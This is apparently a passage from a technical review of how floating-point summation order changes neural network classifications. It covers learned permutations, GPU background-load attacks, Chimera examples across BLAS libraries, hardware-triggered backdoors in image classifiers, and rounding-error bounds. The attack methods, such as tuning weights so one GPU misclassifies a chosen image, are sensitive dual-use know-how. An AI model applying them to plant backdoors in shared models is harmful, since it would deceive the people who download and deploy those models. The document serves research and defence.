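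Comparing the learned permutations with random ones, using equal computation, would show whether the gradient helps. The graph-network test below used 1,000 optimisation steps, each taking at least as much computation as one ordinary run. A fair control would therefore test at least 1,000 random orders per input and count a flip if any of them changes the class. The gradient would be unnecessary if the random orders produced as many flips as the learned permutations, while far fewer flips would suggest that the analysis above is missing something about the method. The study's repeated runs can't serve as this control because arrival orders on a GPU resemble each other much more than random orders do. Testing a few sorted orders as well would add little computation.

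### Moving terms without regrouping them

A permutation matrix changes which term sits at which leaf of the addition tree, but not the tree's shape. If the program adds from left to right, the method can produce only orders that add one term at a time to a running sum. These account for 12 of the 15 possible trees for four terms, but only about 5 per cent of those for ten.

The missing trees can be the worst ones. Take 995, 19, −995 and −11 in three-digit decimal arithmetic, with an exact sum of 8. All 12 one-at-a-time orders give 4, 5 or 8, so their largest error is 4. Adding in pairs gives

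(995 + 19) + (−995 − 11) = 1010 − 1010 = 0,

an error of 8. The first pair rounds from 1014 down to 1010 and the second from −1006 to −1010, and both errors lower the total. In every one-at-a-time order, at most one of the additions rounds. A search limited to permutations would therefore report half of the true worst case.

Park and colleagues avoid this limit by letting any two partial sums merge at each step. Cankaya notes that real matrix multiplications also group their terms. Left-to-right permutations can therefore miss groupings that the hardware uses and include orders that it can't produce. A better search would recover the kernel's summation tree with a tool such as FPRev and vary only the parts that can change, such as the order in which blocks merge.

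The restriction matters less for the graph networks in Shanmugavelu and colleagues' test, because atomic addition of single messages produces only one-at-a-time orders.

### Tuning a background load

The same study includes a search on real hardware, which needs no permutation matrix. Shanmugavelu and colleagues run a second job alongside the classifier to try to influence the GPU's scheduling, which they call an external workload attack. An attacker only needs to start another job on the same GPU and see which class the model returns.

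The second job multiplies two square matrices, and the search varies their size between 1,000 and 10,000 rows. For each size, the researchers ran the classifier 1,000 times on one input and measured how often it returned the class they wanted. They chose the next size by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick a promising value. After 100 rounds, they tested the best size in another 1,000 runs. This last test is important because the best of 100 noisy results will look better than it is.

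On the linear classifier, the tuned load produced the desired class in at least 82.7 per cent of runs, including for inputs whose class had never flipped in ordinary repeated runs. It worked up to the same distance from the decision boundary as the researchers' constructed orders.

Every order found this way is reachable because the hardware produced it, so a flip under load requires no assumption about what the scheduler could do. The search can take many runs, up to 100,000 for a single input before the final test. The best matrix size also followed no clear pattern across inputs and differed between GPU families, so a size tuned for one case may be useless for another.

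No one has yet explained how a matrix multiplication can push most runs towards the same wrong class. A load that only made the order more random would spread the results in both directions, so this one must make certain orders recur. Shanmugavelu and colleagues say that studying this would require new tools for observing the GPU's scheduler. They logged arrival orders under load in a separate test, and a natural next step would be to log them during a successful attack.

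They also point out that this could happen by accident on cloud machines where customers share a GPU. Nobody would have tuned the load in that case, so the success rate of a tuned load is a poor guide to how often other customers' ordinary workloads cause flips.

### The graph-network test

Shanmugavelu and colleagues compared repeated runs, learned permutations and background loads on a 10-layer GraphSAGE network for the Cora dataset, running in FP32 on an H100. They trained 100 copies of the network from the same starting weights and tested each copy on 500 nodes, where each node is a paper.

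For the repeated runs, the researchers processed the test nodes 10,000 times and counted a node as wrong if any run misclassified it. They optimised the learned permutations for 1,000 steps. They counted the background load as successful if it caused a misclassification in at least 75 per cent of 1,000 runs, a threshold they call arbitrary. They prevented the software from switching kernels during the tests, which removes another possible cause of different outputs.

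They repeated all this on inputs they had altered to make classification harder. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts the input once in the direction that raises the loss, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does so in several smaller steps. A third method, which they call targeted, reduces the margin, and a fourth adds random noise. The number ε scales each alteration. The table shows the average number of correct nodes and the standard deviation across the 100 networks for the unaltered inputs and six of the 20 altered sets.

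| Input | Deterministic kernels | 10,000 repeated runs | Learned permutations | Background load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 405 ± 9 | 405 ± 11 | 402 ± 8 | 403 ± 8 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 340 ± 9 | 340 ± 10 | 321 ± 16 | 328 ± 9 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 326 ± 9 | 326 ± 9 | 309 ± 8 | 313 ± 7 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 301 ± 9 | 301 ± 9 | 287 ± 14 | 292 ± 15 |
| Random noise, ε = 0.1 | 402 ± 9 | 402 ± 9 | 383 ± 18 | 389 ± 20 |
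| Targeted, ε = 0.01 | 316 ± 9 | 316 ± 10 | 298 ± 21 | 303 ± 21 |
| Targeted, ε = 0.1 | 293 ± 9 | 293 ± 9 | 284 ± 15 | 288 ± 17 |

Ten thousand ordinary runs had the same average accuracy as the deterministic kernels in all 21 settings, so they found almost no extra errors, while both searches lowered the average in 13 settings. The learned permutations never did worse than the load search, and in the unaltered case they found only one more wrong node on average.

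How far accuracy drops under the background load depends on the 75 per cent threshold. With a threshold of 85 per cent the attack had no effect, so the successful loads must have caused misclassifications in 75 to 85 per cent of runs. With a threshold of 20 per cent or less, Shanmugavelu and colleagues describe the attack as always effective, and the accuracy came closer to that of the learned permutations. The two searches also use different criteria for success, since a learned permutation has to produce a flip only once.

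The standard deviations describe how much the 100 trained networks differ, not how much one network's result varies between runs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues seem to confuse the two when they cite the large errors for unaltered inputs as evidence that summation order affects them. The spread is almost as large with deterministic kernels, where the order at inference doesn't vary.

The standard deviation divided by the square root of 100 is a better guide to the uncertainty of an average, and here it is about one or two nodes. A drop of 19 nodes is well beyond that. The drop from 405 to 402 is less certain, at a little over twice the combined uncertainty if we treat the two columns as independent. They are not independent, because the same networks appear in both. The standard deviation of the drop within each network would therefore be more informative, but the table doesn't include it.

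The paper's headline figure is a drop in accuracy of up to 4.6 per cent, which it attributes to the background load under the targeted attack with ε = 0.01. For this case, the table shows a drop from 316 to 303 correct nodes. The difference of 13 nodes is 2.6 per cent of the 500 tested and 4.1 per cent of the original 316. No load in the table lowers the average by more than 13 nodes. The largest drop under learned permutations is 19 nodes, or 3.8 per cent of the 500.

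In the August 2025 revision of their abstract, Shanmugavelu and colleagues write that robustness may be overestimated "up to 4.6", with no percentage sign or other unit. The nearest match is the fall from 301 to 287 under PGD with ε = 0.1, a drop of 4.65 per cent, but that involves a different attack and learned permutations instead of a load. The 4.6 might also come from a single network and not from the averages.

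The pattern of the drops is also odd. With random noise, the learned permutations lowered the average by two nodes at ε = 0.00001, by none at the next three noise levels, and by 19 at ε = 0.1. Yet even the strongest noise, by itself, reduced the number of correct nodes by only three. It isn't obvious why such mild noise would leave so many nodes that a rounding error could flip, and the paper doesn't explain it.

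Even the small drop for unaltered inputs is surprisingly large for FP32. Three nodes per network is 0.6 per cent of all predictions. Suppose one node in 100 had a margin below 0.01, and the share of nodes below a small threshold were proportional to that threshold, as Cooper and colleagues found in language models. Flipping 0.6 per cent of the nodes would then take shifts of about 0.006. In a 2024 test of a two-layer GraphSAGE by the group that reported the drop, nondeterministic inference caused an average relative change in the outputs of only 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

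Ten layers may amplify rounding errors far more than two, and an order found by search can cause larger errors than an ordinary one. Repeated averaging over neighbours might also make the nodes so similar that their margins are close to zero, but then the 10,000 ordinary runs should have flipped some of them too. A mistake in how the permutations handle the graph's edges could explain the results from the learned permutations, but not those from the background load, which uses no permutation matrix. Comparing the flipped nodes' margins with the shift in their logits under each order would show whether rounding alone can explain the flips.

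## Searching for inputs on which two implementations disagree

A tester can search for an input that two existing, unmodified implementations classify differently, instead of fixing the input and varying the summation order. An implementation here is one combination of library and hardware running the trained network.

This search is easier because the tester can choose the margin. An ordinary input may have a large margin, but moving it to the decision boundary makes the margin almost zero, so a tiny difference between implementations is enough to make them disagree. Gradients show which way the boundary lies because changing a pixel, unlike reordering a sum, changes the logits even in exact arithmetic. The tester only has to run both implementations and doesn't need to know how either one adds.

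Two programs add inputs of the form 1000, x, x and −1000 in three-digit decimal arithmetic and answer "yes" if the total exceeds 5. Program A computes (1000 + x) + (x − 1000), and program B computes ((1000 − 1000) + x) + x.

| x | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, no | 0, no |
| 10 | 20, yes | 20, yes |
| 5 | 5, no | 10, yes |

The third attempt, halfway between the first two, finds a disagreement. The programs disagree for every x above 2.5 and up to 5. Disagreements can also occur on any path from an input where both programs return "no" to one where both return "yes". Each program must switch somewhere on the path, and unless both switch at exactly the same steps, some input on the path gets two different answers.

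### Boundary samples

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, built inputs like these to identify a processor from the predicted class alone. A cloud customer could use them to check that the provider supplied the hardware they had rented. The researchers called the inputs boundary samples and found them with a modified version of the fast gradient sign method:

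new x = x + l × α × δ × sign(gradient).

Here δ is the gap between the two highest confidences, so the steps shrink near the boundary. The factor l is 1 or −1 and reverses the direction when the image crosses it. The search stops when δ is below 10⁻⁸ or after 300 steps.

They made 100 boundary samples for each of three datasets. The predicted class differed between processors for 48 per cent of the MNIST samples (handwritten digits), 12 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST samples (clothing pictures) and 3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 samples (small photographs). In one example, the network labelled a digit "9" on an Intel processor, with a confidence of 0.49980018 against 0.49979922 for the runner-up. On an AMD processor it labelled the same digit "4", with 0.49979982 against 0.49979958.

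Later that year, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *iNNformant*, tried to single out one of four processor types by finding an image that it labels differently from the other three. Their new search first moved an image close to the decision boundary on a local machine. It then ran the image on all four types and used their gradients to move it between their slightly different boundaries. The search succeeded for 70.5 per cent of 400 clothing pictures and 28.25 per cent of 400 CIFAR-10 photographs. On ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, it found no such image in a reasonable time.

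The researchers used peak signal-to-noise ratio to measure how much each image changed, with higher values meaning smaller changes. Most samples were above 45 decibels. At that value, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel is about 0.6 per cent of the brightness range, or 1.4 of the 255 steps in an eight-bit image. By selecting the best samples, they could identify all four types while staying above 70 decibels, where the typical change is 0.08 of a step or less. Saving such an image in eight bits would round nearly every pixel back to its original value. Schlögl and colleagues recognised this conflict between small changes and eight-bit storage, and left eight-bit boundary samples as an open problem.

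### Six linear algebra libraries

In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) found eight-bit images, which they call Chimera examples, that a neural network classifies differently depending on which library multiplies the matrices. Most such libraries follow a standard called BLAS, which specifies what each operation should compute but not the order of the steps.

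They ran PyTorch with six libraries. Comparisons among OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen and Intel MKL used the same Intel server. Apple Accelerate ran on a MacBook Air and NVIDIA's cuBLAS ran on an RTX 3090 GPU, so comparisons involving either of these also involve different hardware. All the networks used FP32 and processed one image at a time, so batch size could not affect the summation order.

For each pair of libraries, the search works as follows:

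1. Move a test image towards the decision boundary for 2,000 steps, using one library.
2. Round the image to eight bits and classify it with both libraries. Stop if the classes differ.
3. Otherwise, calculate a gradient with each library at the rounded image. The first library's target is the correct class, and the second's is a different class picked at random.
4. Average the two gradients, use the result to move the unrounded image, and return to step 2, up to 3,000 times.

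The conflicting targets keep the image near the boundary. The two libraries compute almost the same probabilities, so with the usual cross-entropy loss the average loss is close to

−½(ln p₁ + ln p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two target classes. Since p₁ + p₂ can't exceed 1, this loss is lowest when both are ½, which is a point on the boundary between the two classes.

| Data and network | Images per pair | Two CPU libraries | cuBLAS and a CPU library |
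|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, two linear layers | 1,024 | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 1,024 | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNetV2-S | 128 | 27–44% | 100% |

The percentages are the shares of searches that succeeded, and each range covers the different pairs of libraries. Each success is a valid image that two widely used libraries assign to different classes when each adds in an order it actually uses. Because the libraries already use these orders, there is no need to check whether hardware can produce them, as there is with a learned permutation.

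But the search made these images to cause disagreement, so its success rate doesn't show how often ordinary images flip. In the MNIST example above, the gap between the two leading confidences shifted by about 10⁻⁶ between the Intel and AMD processors. If one ordinary image in 100 has a gap below 0.01, and smaller gaps are proportionally rarer, only about one image in a million has a gap small enough to flip. A test set of 10,000 images would probably contain none.

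A search that finds no disagreement is weak evidence that two implementations agree. Möller and colleagues also tried three older methods on the same task, including the 2021 boundary-sample search.

| Search method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, two CPU libraries | CIFAR-10, cuBLAS and a CPU library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera search | 19.19% | 13.61% | 95.26% |
| Boundary samples | 0% | 1.41% | 67.38% |
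| Halving the distance between two images | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 18.14% |
| Ordinary adversarial attack | 0% | 0% | 1.76% |

The boundary-sample method found no disagreements on Fashion-MNIST, while the Chimera search found one from about every fifth image. The older methods weren't designed to produce eight-bit images, which probably explains much of the difference. Halving the distance works in the three-digit example because the region of disagreement is wide compared with the steps.

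### How eight-bit images fit into narrow gaps

To measure the regions of disagreement, Möller and colleagues added random noise to the images they had found and checked whether the libraries still disagreed. They measured the noise in units in the last place (ULP), where one ULP is the step from one FP32 number to the next. Most of the images lay in a small pocket of disagreement. Between CPU libraries, the pockets rarely extended beyond 100 ULP, while on CIFAR-10 with cuBLAS they reached up to 100,000. (The paper's conclusion gives 10,000 as the upper end.)

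For a pixel in the brighter half of the range, one eight-bit step is about 66,000 ULP, so a pocket of 100 ULP is hundreds of times narrower than the spacing between allowed pixel values. The search can still succeed because it can adjust many pixels at once. A Fashion-MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and raising some by one step while lowering others gives an enormous number of slightly different margins, some of them extremely close to zero.

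Each Chimera example is a valid eight-bit image, so a lossless file format preserves it exactly. A lossy format such as JPEG can change many pixels by one or more intensity levels, which would probably move the image out of a narrow region where the implementations disagree.

The width of a pocket doesn't measure how far an image had to move to reach it. Möller and colleagues don't report that distance, and their search isn't designed to keep it small. The decibel figures for the 2021 boundary samples do measure the distance, but for images that were not rounded to eight bits.

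### Defences

Möller and colleagues first tested adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs. It reduced the success rate of their search by 30 to 40 per cent, but lengthening the first stage of the search recovered some of the loss. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary, but the libraries still disagree in narrow pockets along it.

Their own defence adds a little noise to every input before classification. The noise depends on the input and a secret key, so the same image always gets the same noise, but an attacker without the key can't predict it. They set the noise to the size of the largest pockets they had measured, 1,000 ULP for Fashion-MNIST and 100,000 for CIFAR-10. With the noise added, every search failed except 0.69 per cent of those between CPU libraries on CIFAR-10, and the networks' accuracy did not fall.

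The defence makes it hard to target a pocket deliberately, but it doesn't make the libraries agree. The noise can move an ordinary image into a pocket as well as out of one, so I expect the flip rate for ordinary images to stay about the same.

### Moving the boundary to the input

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, kept the image fixed and changed the network's weights until two GPUs classified the image differently. This is a security risk for anyone who downloads a trained network, because its supplier could make it misclassify a chosen image on only one type of GPU. One of their experiments isolates the effect of summation order.

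The researchers used five NVIDIA GPU set-ups and three ImageNet classifiers. They trained each network to place the decision boundary close to a chosen image, then tried small modifications until the two GPU set-ups in a pair gave different classifications. In FP32 this worked in at least 94 per cent of attempts for almost every pair. The exception was ResNet-18 on an ordinary A100 and a partitioned one, where the results were bit-identical, so no image could be classified differently.

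One of the modifications changes only the order of addition. If a network multiplies by two matrices W₁ and W₂ in succession, a permutation matrix P can rearrange the terms without changing the exact product:

(W₁P)(P⁻¹W₂) = W₁W₂.

(The paper prints P in front of W₁, where it would not cancel.) For a vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention, moving the boundary alone made the GPUs disagree in 56 per cent of attempts. Trying reordered versions as well raised this to 90 per cent. Flipping a few bits in the weights instead, which changes the function even in exact arithmetic, gave 94 per cent, and combining both methods gave 96 per cent.

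The increase from 56 to 90 per cent is good evidence that summation order matters near the boundary, because the reordered weights represent the same function in exact arithmetic. It also suggests that a simple search over orders is enough when the margin is close to zero. But the search could try many orders for each image, so the result doesn't show how often a single reordering would cause a disagreement.

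### Separating summation order from other causes

Two implementations can disagree for reasons other than the order of addition. The large difference between cuBLAS and the CPU libraries on CIFAR-10 seems to come from the convolutions. On Fashion-MNIST, where the network has no convolutions, cuBLAS disagreed with the CPU libraries about as often as the CPU libraries disagreed with each other. Möller and colleagues found in PyTorch's code that all the CPU versions appear to share one convolution routine, while the GPU has its own.

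The disagreements between CPU libraries should therefore come from the linear layers, most likely because the libraries sum in different orders. The ImageNet network has only one linear layer, which adds 1,280 products for each class. If the same explanation holds for this network, that layer was enough for the search to succeed in 27 to 44 per cent of attempts.

The GPU's convolutions may differ in more than summation order. The GPU may have used Winograd convolution, as some GPUs did in the 2023 survey of 75 platforms, or lower precision. By default, PyTorch lets convolutions on GPUs like the RTX 3090 use the TF32 format, which keeps only 10 of FP32's 23 fraction bits. Möller and colleagues write that they used 23 bits throughout, but don't mention this setting. If it was on, lower precision could explain much of the 95 per cent success rate and the unusually wide pockets.

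Fused multiply-add can also make two implementations disagree, even when they perform the same steps in the same order. It computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two, and Schlögl and colleagues note that some CPUs support it in their vector instructions. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 gives 0. A fused operation subtracts before it rounds and gives 0.0001.

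Software can also rewrite the calculation before it starts. In *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme used TensorFlow Lite, which can save the plan for a calculation to run on another machine. Each plan gave identical results on three different processors, but plans made on different processors could give different results even on the same machine. The processors' arithmetic was therefore not the cause. The plans might differ in summation order, but TensorFlow Lite also combines constants and removes small parts of the network when it makes a plan, so we can't tell from this experiment whether summation order caused the different results.

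To locate the differences more precisely, Möller and colleagues ran the first layers of a network on one GPU and the rest on another, then moved the switching point one layer at a time. In the vision transformer, the first layer, which is its only convolution, often contributed most. For some pairs of GPUs, this layer made no measurable difference, yet the attack worked just as often, so the small differences in the linear and attention layers were enough for it to succeed.

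This method identifies the layer but not the cause. To test summation order by itself, a researcher could recover each library's addition tree with a tool such as FPRev, then run both trees in one program that multiplies and rounds identically for each. If a Chimera example still gets two different classes, the difference must come from summation order alone.

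## Error bounds that hold for every order

An error bound is a proved limit on the rounding error for every summation order, including orders that repeated runs and searches miss. Computing it requires only the number of terms, their sizes and the unit roundoff u. But the limit may be far above the error that any order actually produces.

### Counting the roundings

Follow one term of a sum from its leaf to the root of the addition tree. Each addition on the way rounds once, which multiplies the term by a factor 1 + d, with |d| ≤ u. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 additions, so no term passes through more than n − 1 of them, whatever the tree's shape. The computed total is therefore

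x₁(1 + θ₁) + … + xₙ(1 + θₙ),

where each 1 + θ is a product of at most n − 1 such factors. The largest possible product is (1 + u)^(n−1). If (n − 1)u is below 1, this product is at most 1/(1 − (n − 1)u), because 1 + u ≤ 1/(1 − u) and (1 − u)^(n−1) ≥ 1 − (n − 1)u. Subtracting 1 gives

|θ| ≤ g = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

The smallest product, (1 − u)^(n−1), is at most (n − 1)u below 1 and so satisfies the same limit. The error of the total is then at most

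g × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) uses this classical bound with n in place of n − 1, because each multiplication in a dot product also rounds once.

For 1000, 4, 4 and −1000 in three-digit decimal arithmetic, g is 0.0152 and the absolute values add up to 2008, so no order can be off by more than 30.6. The worst of the 15 trees is off by 8. Two trees can differ by at most twice the bound, 61.2, and the largest actual difference is 10.

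The bound is relative to the sum of the absolute values, not to the total. If all the terms have the same sign, the two are equal in magnitude and g limits the relative error. Here the total is only 8, so the bound allows a relative error of 382 per cent.

### Jeannerod and Rump's sharper form

Jeannerod and Rump removed the denominator from g. Brower, Caday and Gunnels (2026), in *Providing Accuracy Guarantees for the Fixed-Point Emulation of Matrix Multiplication*, restate their result for a dot product of k terms, whose error is at most ku times the sum of the absolute products. For a plain sum of n terms, the limit is

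(n − 1)u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

and it holds for every n.

The proof for a plain sum also uses the fact that, under rounding to nearest, the rounding error of a + b cannot exceed |b|, because a is itself a floating-point number and lies |b| away from the true sum. By the same argument, the error cannot exceed |a|.

Suppose a tree joins two subtrees with k and m leaves that both satisfy the bound, and let A and B be the sums of the absolute values of their leaves. The bound for the whole tree allows an error of (k + m − 1)u(A + B). The subtrees use up at most (k − 1)uA + (m − 1)uB of this, which leaves muA + kuB for the last rounding. There are two cases to check:

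- If B is at most uA, the last rounding error is no larger than the second subtree's computed total. That total is at most B + (m − 1)uB, which is at most muA. The same argument works with the subtrees exchanged.
- Otherwise uA is less than B and uB is less than A. The last rounding error is at most u times the sum of the two computed totals, or u(A + (k − 1)uA + B + (m − 1)uB). Replacing uA by B and uB by A inside the brackets gives at most muA + kuB.

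A single leaf has no error, so the bound holds for trees of every size and shape.

### Long sums in BF16

In BF16, u is 1/256, so (n − 1)u reaches 1 at 257 terms. The denominator of g is then zero, and for longer sums g is negative, so the classical bound fails. The bound is already uninformative at 129 terms, where g is 1 and the error can be as large as the sum of the absolute values. The denominator reaches zero at 2,049 terms in FP16 and at 16,777,217 in FP32.

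Jeannerod and Rump's bound still holds at 257 terms, but it too allows an error of 100 per cent there. Real sums can come close to this. For example, adding 1,000 ones in BF16, one at a time, gives 256, an error of 74 per cent. The running total is exact up to 256, where neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart. The next sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds to 256, so the total stops growing. Adding the same ones in pairs gives exactly 1,000.

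Most kernels in BF16 models avoid this problem because, as Zhu and colleagues found, they add in FP32. The product of two BF16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits, so FP32 stores it exactly unless it is too large or too small for the format. Only the additions introduce rounding error, with FP32's much smaller u, until the kernel stores the result in BF16. Storing it adds a relative error of up to 0.4 per cent.

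### Tree height

The classical bound assumes that a term may pass through all n − 1 additions. In many trees no term does. The height h of a tree is the largest number of additions between any leaf and the root. Hallman and Ipsen (2022), in *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation*, prove that the error is at most

(1 + u)^h × hu × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

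Adding the terms one at a time gives a tree of height n − 1, so this bound is almost the same as the classical one. A balanced pairwise tree has height ⌈log₂ n⌉, which is 10 for 1,000 terms.

Knowing part of the order also tightens the bound. The earlier program sums 1,000 terms in eight blocks of 125 and merges the blocks atomically. If each block adds its terms one at a time, a term passes through at most 124 additions in its block and seven in the merge, so the height is at most 131 regardless of the order in which the blocks arrive. The resulting bound covers every order this program can produce and is almost eight times smaller than the bound for all orders.

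| 1,000 terms in FP32 | Error bound as a multiple of u | Error bound relative to the sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | 999 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Eight blocks of 125, merged in any order | 131 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One-at-a-time order, probabilistic, λ = 4 | 126 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Balanced tree | 10 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

### Bounds that hold with high probability

The probabilistic figure in the table rests on the idea that rounding errors partly cancel. Some are positive and some negative, so their sum should grow like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Hallman and Ipsen turn this into a bound by making two assumptions. Each rounding error has an average of zero, and the earlier errors don't affect the expected value of the next one. The errors needn't be fully independent. To a close approximation, the error is then at most

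λ√h × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

with a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2). For λ = 4, the chance of a larger error is at most 0.07 per cent. For a one-at-a-time order, √h is about √n, which gives 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for 1,000 terms. For the balanced tree the formula doesn't help, because 4√10 is 12.6, more than the 10 that the ordinary bound already guarantees.

Rounding to nearest is deterministic. The assumptions therefore model how the errors behave over many different sums, and they can be false for a particular one. They are false for the sum of 1,000 ones in BF16, because every addition makes an error of −1 once the total reaches 256, so the errors don't average zero. For λ = 4, Beuzeville and colleagues' version of the bound allows an error of only 667, even with the terms that the simple formula leaves out, but the actual error is 744. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random,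 satisfies the assumptions, but a single rounding can then be off by up to 2u.

The probability also applies only to a single order chosen without looking at its errors. A search for the worst order picks one whose errors add up instead of cancelling. One way to cover all orders is to add up the chances that the bound fails for each. For 1,000 terms added one at a time, keeping the total below 1 per cent requires a λ of about 109. The limit is then about 3,400u, more than three times the 999u that holds with certainty. The probabilistic bound is useful for a typical order, but this method does not give a better limit on the worst one.

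### Average and worst orders

Brower and colleagues at NVIDIA used a similar model to distinguish the typical order from the worst one. They wanted to know how accurate FP64 matrix multiplication is, so that a substitute built from low-precision integer arithmetic could match it. They considered a dot product that uses fused multiply-add to add k products one at a time, in any order.

In their model, the error of each step is independent and uniformly distributed over the range that rounding to nearest allows. The variance of the result, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

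(cu²/3) × (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²),

where the s are the exact partial sums. The factor c lies between ¼ and 1 and accounts for where the partial sums fall between powers of two. Only the partial sums depend on the order, so an order is bad if its running total is large for many steps. The way to make it large is to put big products of the same sign first. Putting the big products last and placing terms that cancel next to each other keeps it small.

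Brower and colleagues then average the variance over all k! permutations. Write w for the products, z for their exact total, ‖w‖₁ for the sum of their absolute values and ‖w‖₂² for the sum of their squares. The average is

(cu²/18) × (k + 1) × (2z² + ‖w‖₂²).

The formula follows from the average of each squared partial sum. After i steps of a random order, each product is in the running total with probability i/k, and each pair of products with probability i(i − 1)/(k(k − 1)). Adding up over all i gives the formula. For the worst order, the variance is at least

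(cu²/96) × k‖w‖₁².

How much worse the worst order is than the average depends on how much the products cancel. If all the products have the same sign, z² equals ‖w‖₁², and apart from the factor c, the worst variance is at most three times the average. The order therefore matters little for the denominators in attention or the mean square in RMSNorm. If the products cancel, z is small and the worst order can be far worse than the average.

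Take 1,000 products, 500 of them close to 1 and 500 close to −1, with a total of zero. The typical size of a partial sum, measured as a root mean square, is then:

| Order | Typical partial sum |
|---|---|
| Positive and negative products alternate | 0.7 |
| Average over all orders | 13 |
| All positive products first | 289 |

The standard deviation of the error is proportional to these values, so it is about 22 times larger in the worst order than in an average one. c could change this ratio by up to a factor of two. In FP32, the standard deviation for the worst order is at most 0.0003, while the bound for every order is 0.06. The bound is much larger because it allows for every rounding error having the maximum size and the same direction.

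Brower and colleagues' summary table presents the formula for the worst order as the variance to within the factor c, but they prove only that the variance is at least this large. For k equal positive products, the variance is cku²‖w‖₁²/9, more than ten times the formula's value. They also warn that it is not always safe to assume the errors are independent.

### From one sum to a whole network

A bound for a whole network has to cover the errors each layer receives and the errors its own sums add. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives such a bound for networks of linear layers separated by simple activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and adds no rounding error.

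Let D be a limit on how far a layer's computed input vector can be from the exact one, and r a limit on the length of the exact vector. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Write |W| for the same matrix with every weight replaced by its absolute value, and b for the layer's bias. For a layer with n inputs, the limit on the error after the layer is

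new D = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) × D + κ‖|W|‖ × r + u‖b‖,

where κ is about (n + 1)u. A further tiny term covers products close to zero. The part in brackets is the most that the layer can enlarge an existing error, and the rest is the layer's own rounding error. That error depends on |W| because a dot product's rounding error depends on the sum of the absolute products, so cancellation between weights doesn't reduce the bound.

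The limit on the length also grows, to ‖W‖r + ‖b‖, and this is the main reason network bounds become loose. For example, suppose a network has ten layers, each with 512 inputs and outputs, no biases, and independent normal weights with variance 1/512. For each weight matrix, ‖W‖ is about 2 and ‖|W|‖ is about 18. In FP32, each layer's own rounding error is then at most 0.00055r. But r doubles at every layer, and errors from earlier layers can double too, so after ten layers the error bound is 2.8 times the length of the original input.

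Multiplying a typical vector by W leaves its length about the same, and ReLU then sets about half of its entries to zero, which shortens it to about 70 per cent of that length. After ten layers, its length is about 3 per cent of the original, and the error bound is about 90 times the length of the vector itself. The bound is this large because it must cover an input that lies in the direction each matrix stretches most at every layer, which real inputs rarely do.

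The bound can fail if a sum overflows. The largest FP16 number is 65,504, so (60,000 + 60,000) − 60,000 overflows to infinity, while (60,000 − 60,000) + 60,000 gives the correct answer. Murray therefore checks before each layer that the sum of the absolute products, plus an allowance for rounding and the bias, stays below the largest number in the format, which ensures that no summation order can overflow.

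### Rounding errors as changes to the weights

Beuzeville and colleagues look at the same errors in another way. Since each term of a dot product comes out multiplied by 1 + θ, the program computes exactly what it would have computed without rounding if each weight had been slightly different. They prove that this holds for a whole network. The computed output is the exact output of a network with weights A + ΔA, where

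|ΔA| ≤ γ|A|, with γ ≈ (n + ℓ/κ_φ)u

for a layer with n inputs. This is called a backward error bound, because it expresses an error in the output as a change in what went in. The number ℓ counts the rounding errors of the activation function φ, and κ_φ measures how sensitive φ is to relative changes in its input.

The number of roundings is the same for every summation tree, so the theorem covers every order, even if different outputs use different orders. For a layer with 784 inputs in FP32, rounding in the additions and multiplications has the same effect as changing each weight by at most 0.0047 per cent. Every order therefore gives the same result as a network evaluated in exact arithmetic, with weights in a small box around the trained ones. But the orders correspond to only a finite number of points in the box, so a network elsewhere in it might give a different class even if no order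 does.

The relative error of the output is at most about the backward error times the condition number, which measures how strongly small relative changes in the weights and input can affect the output. A small backward error therefore doesn't guarantee a small error in the logits if the condition number is large. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional network had a condition number about ten times that of a fully connected one.

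The ℓ/κ_φ term can become very large for functions that level off. For tanh, Beuzeville and colleagues use ℓ = 2. At an input of 5, tanh is almost flat and κ_φ is about 0.0009, so two rounding errors in the function count as much as 2,200 roundings in the dot product. They recommend higher precision for activation functions in such regions. For comparing summation orders, though, this term exaggerates the risk, because the output of tanh is still accurate to within 2u. The term is large because the bound expresses that small output error as a change in the weights, and where tanh is almost flat, the weights must change a lot to produce it.

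Beuzeville and colleagues also derive probabilistic versions, in which √n replaces n. If the weights are independent with an average of zero, the dot product's share no longer depends on n and is about cu, where c is roughly 2.5. That value assumes that no weight is more than two standard deviations from zero. About one in 20 normally distributed weights falls outside that range, so c should be somewhat larger.

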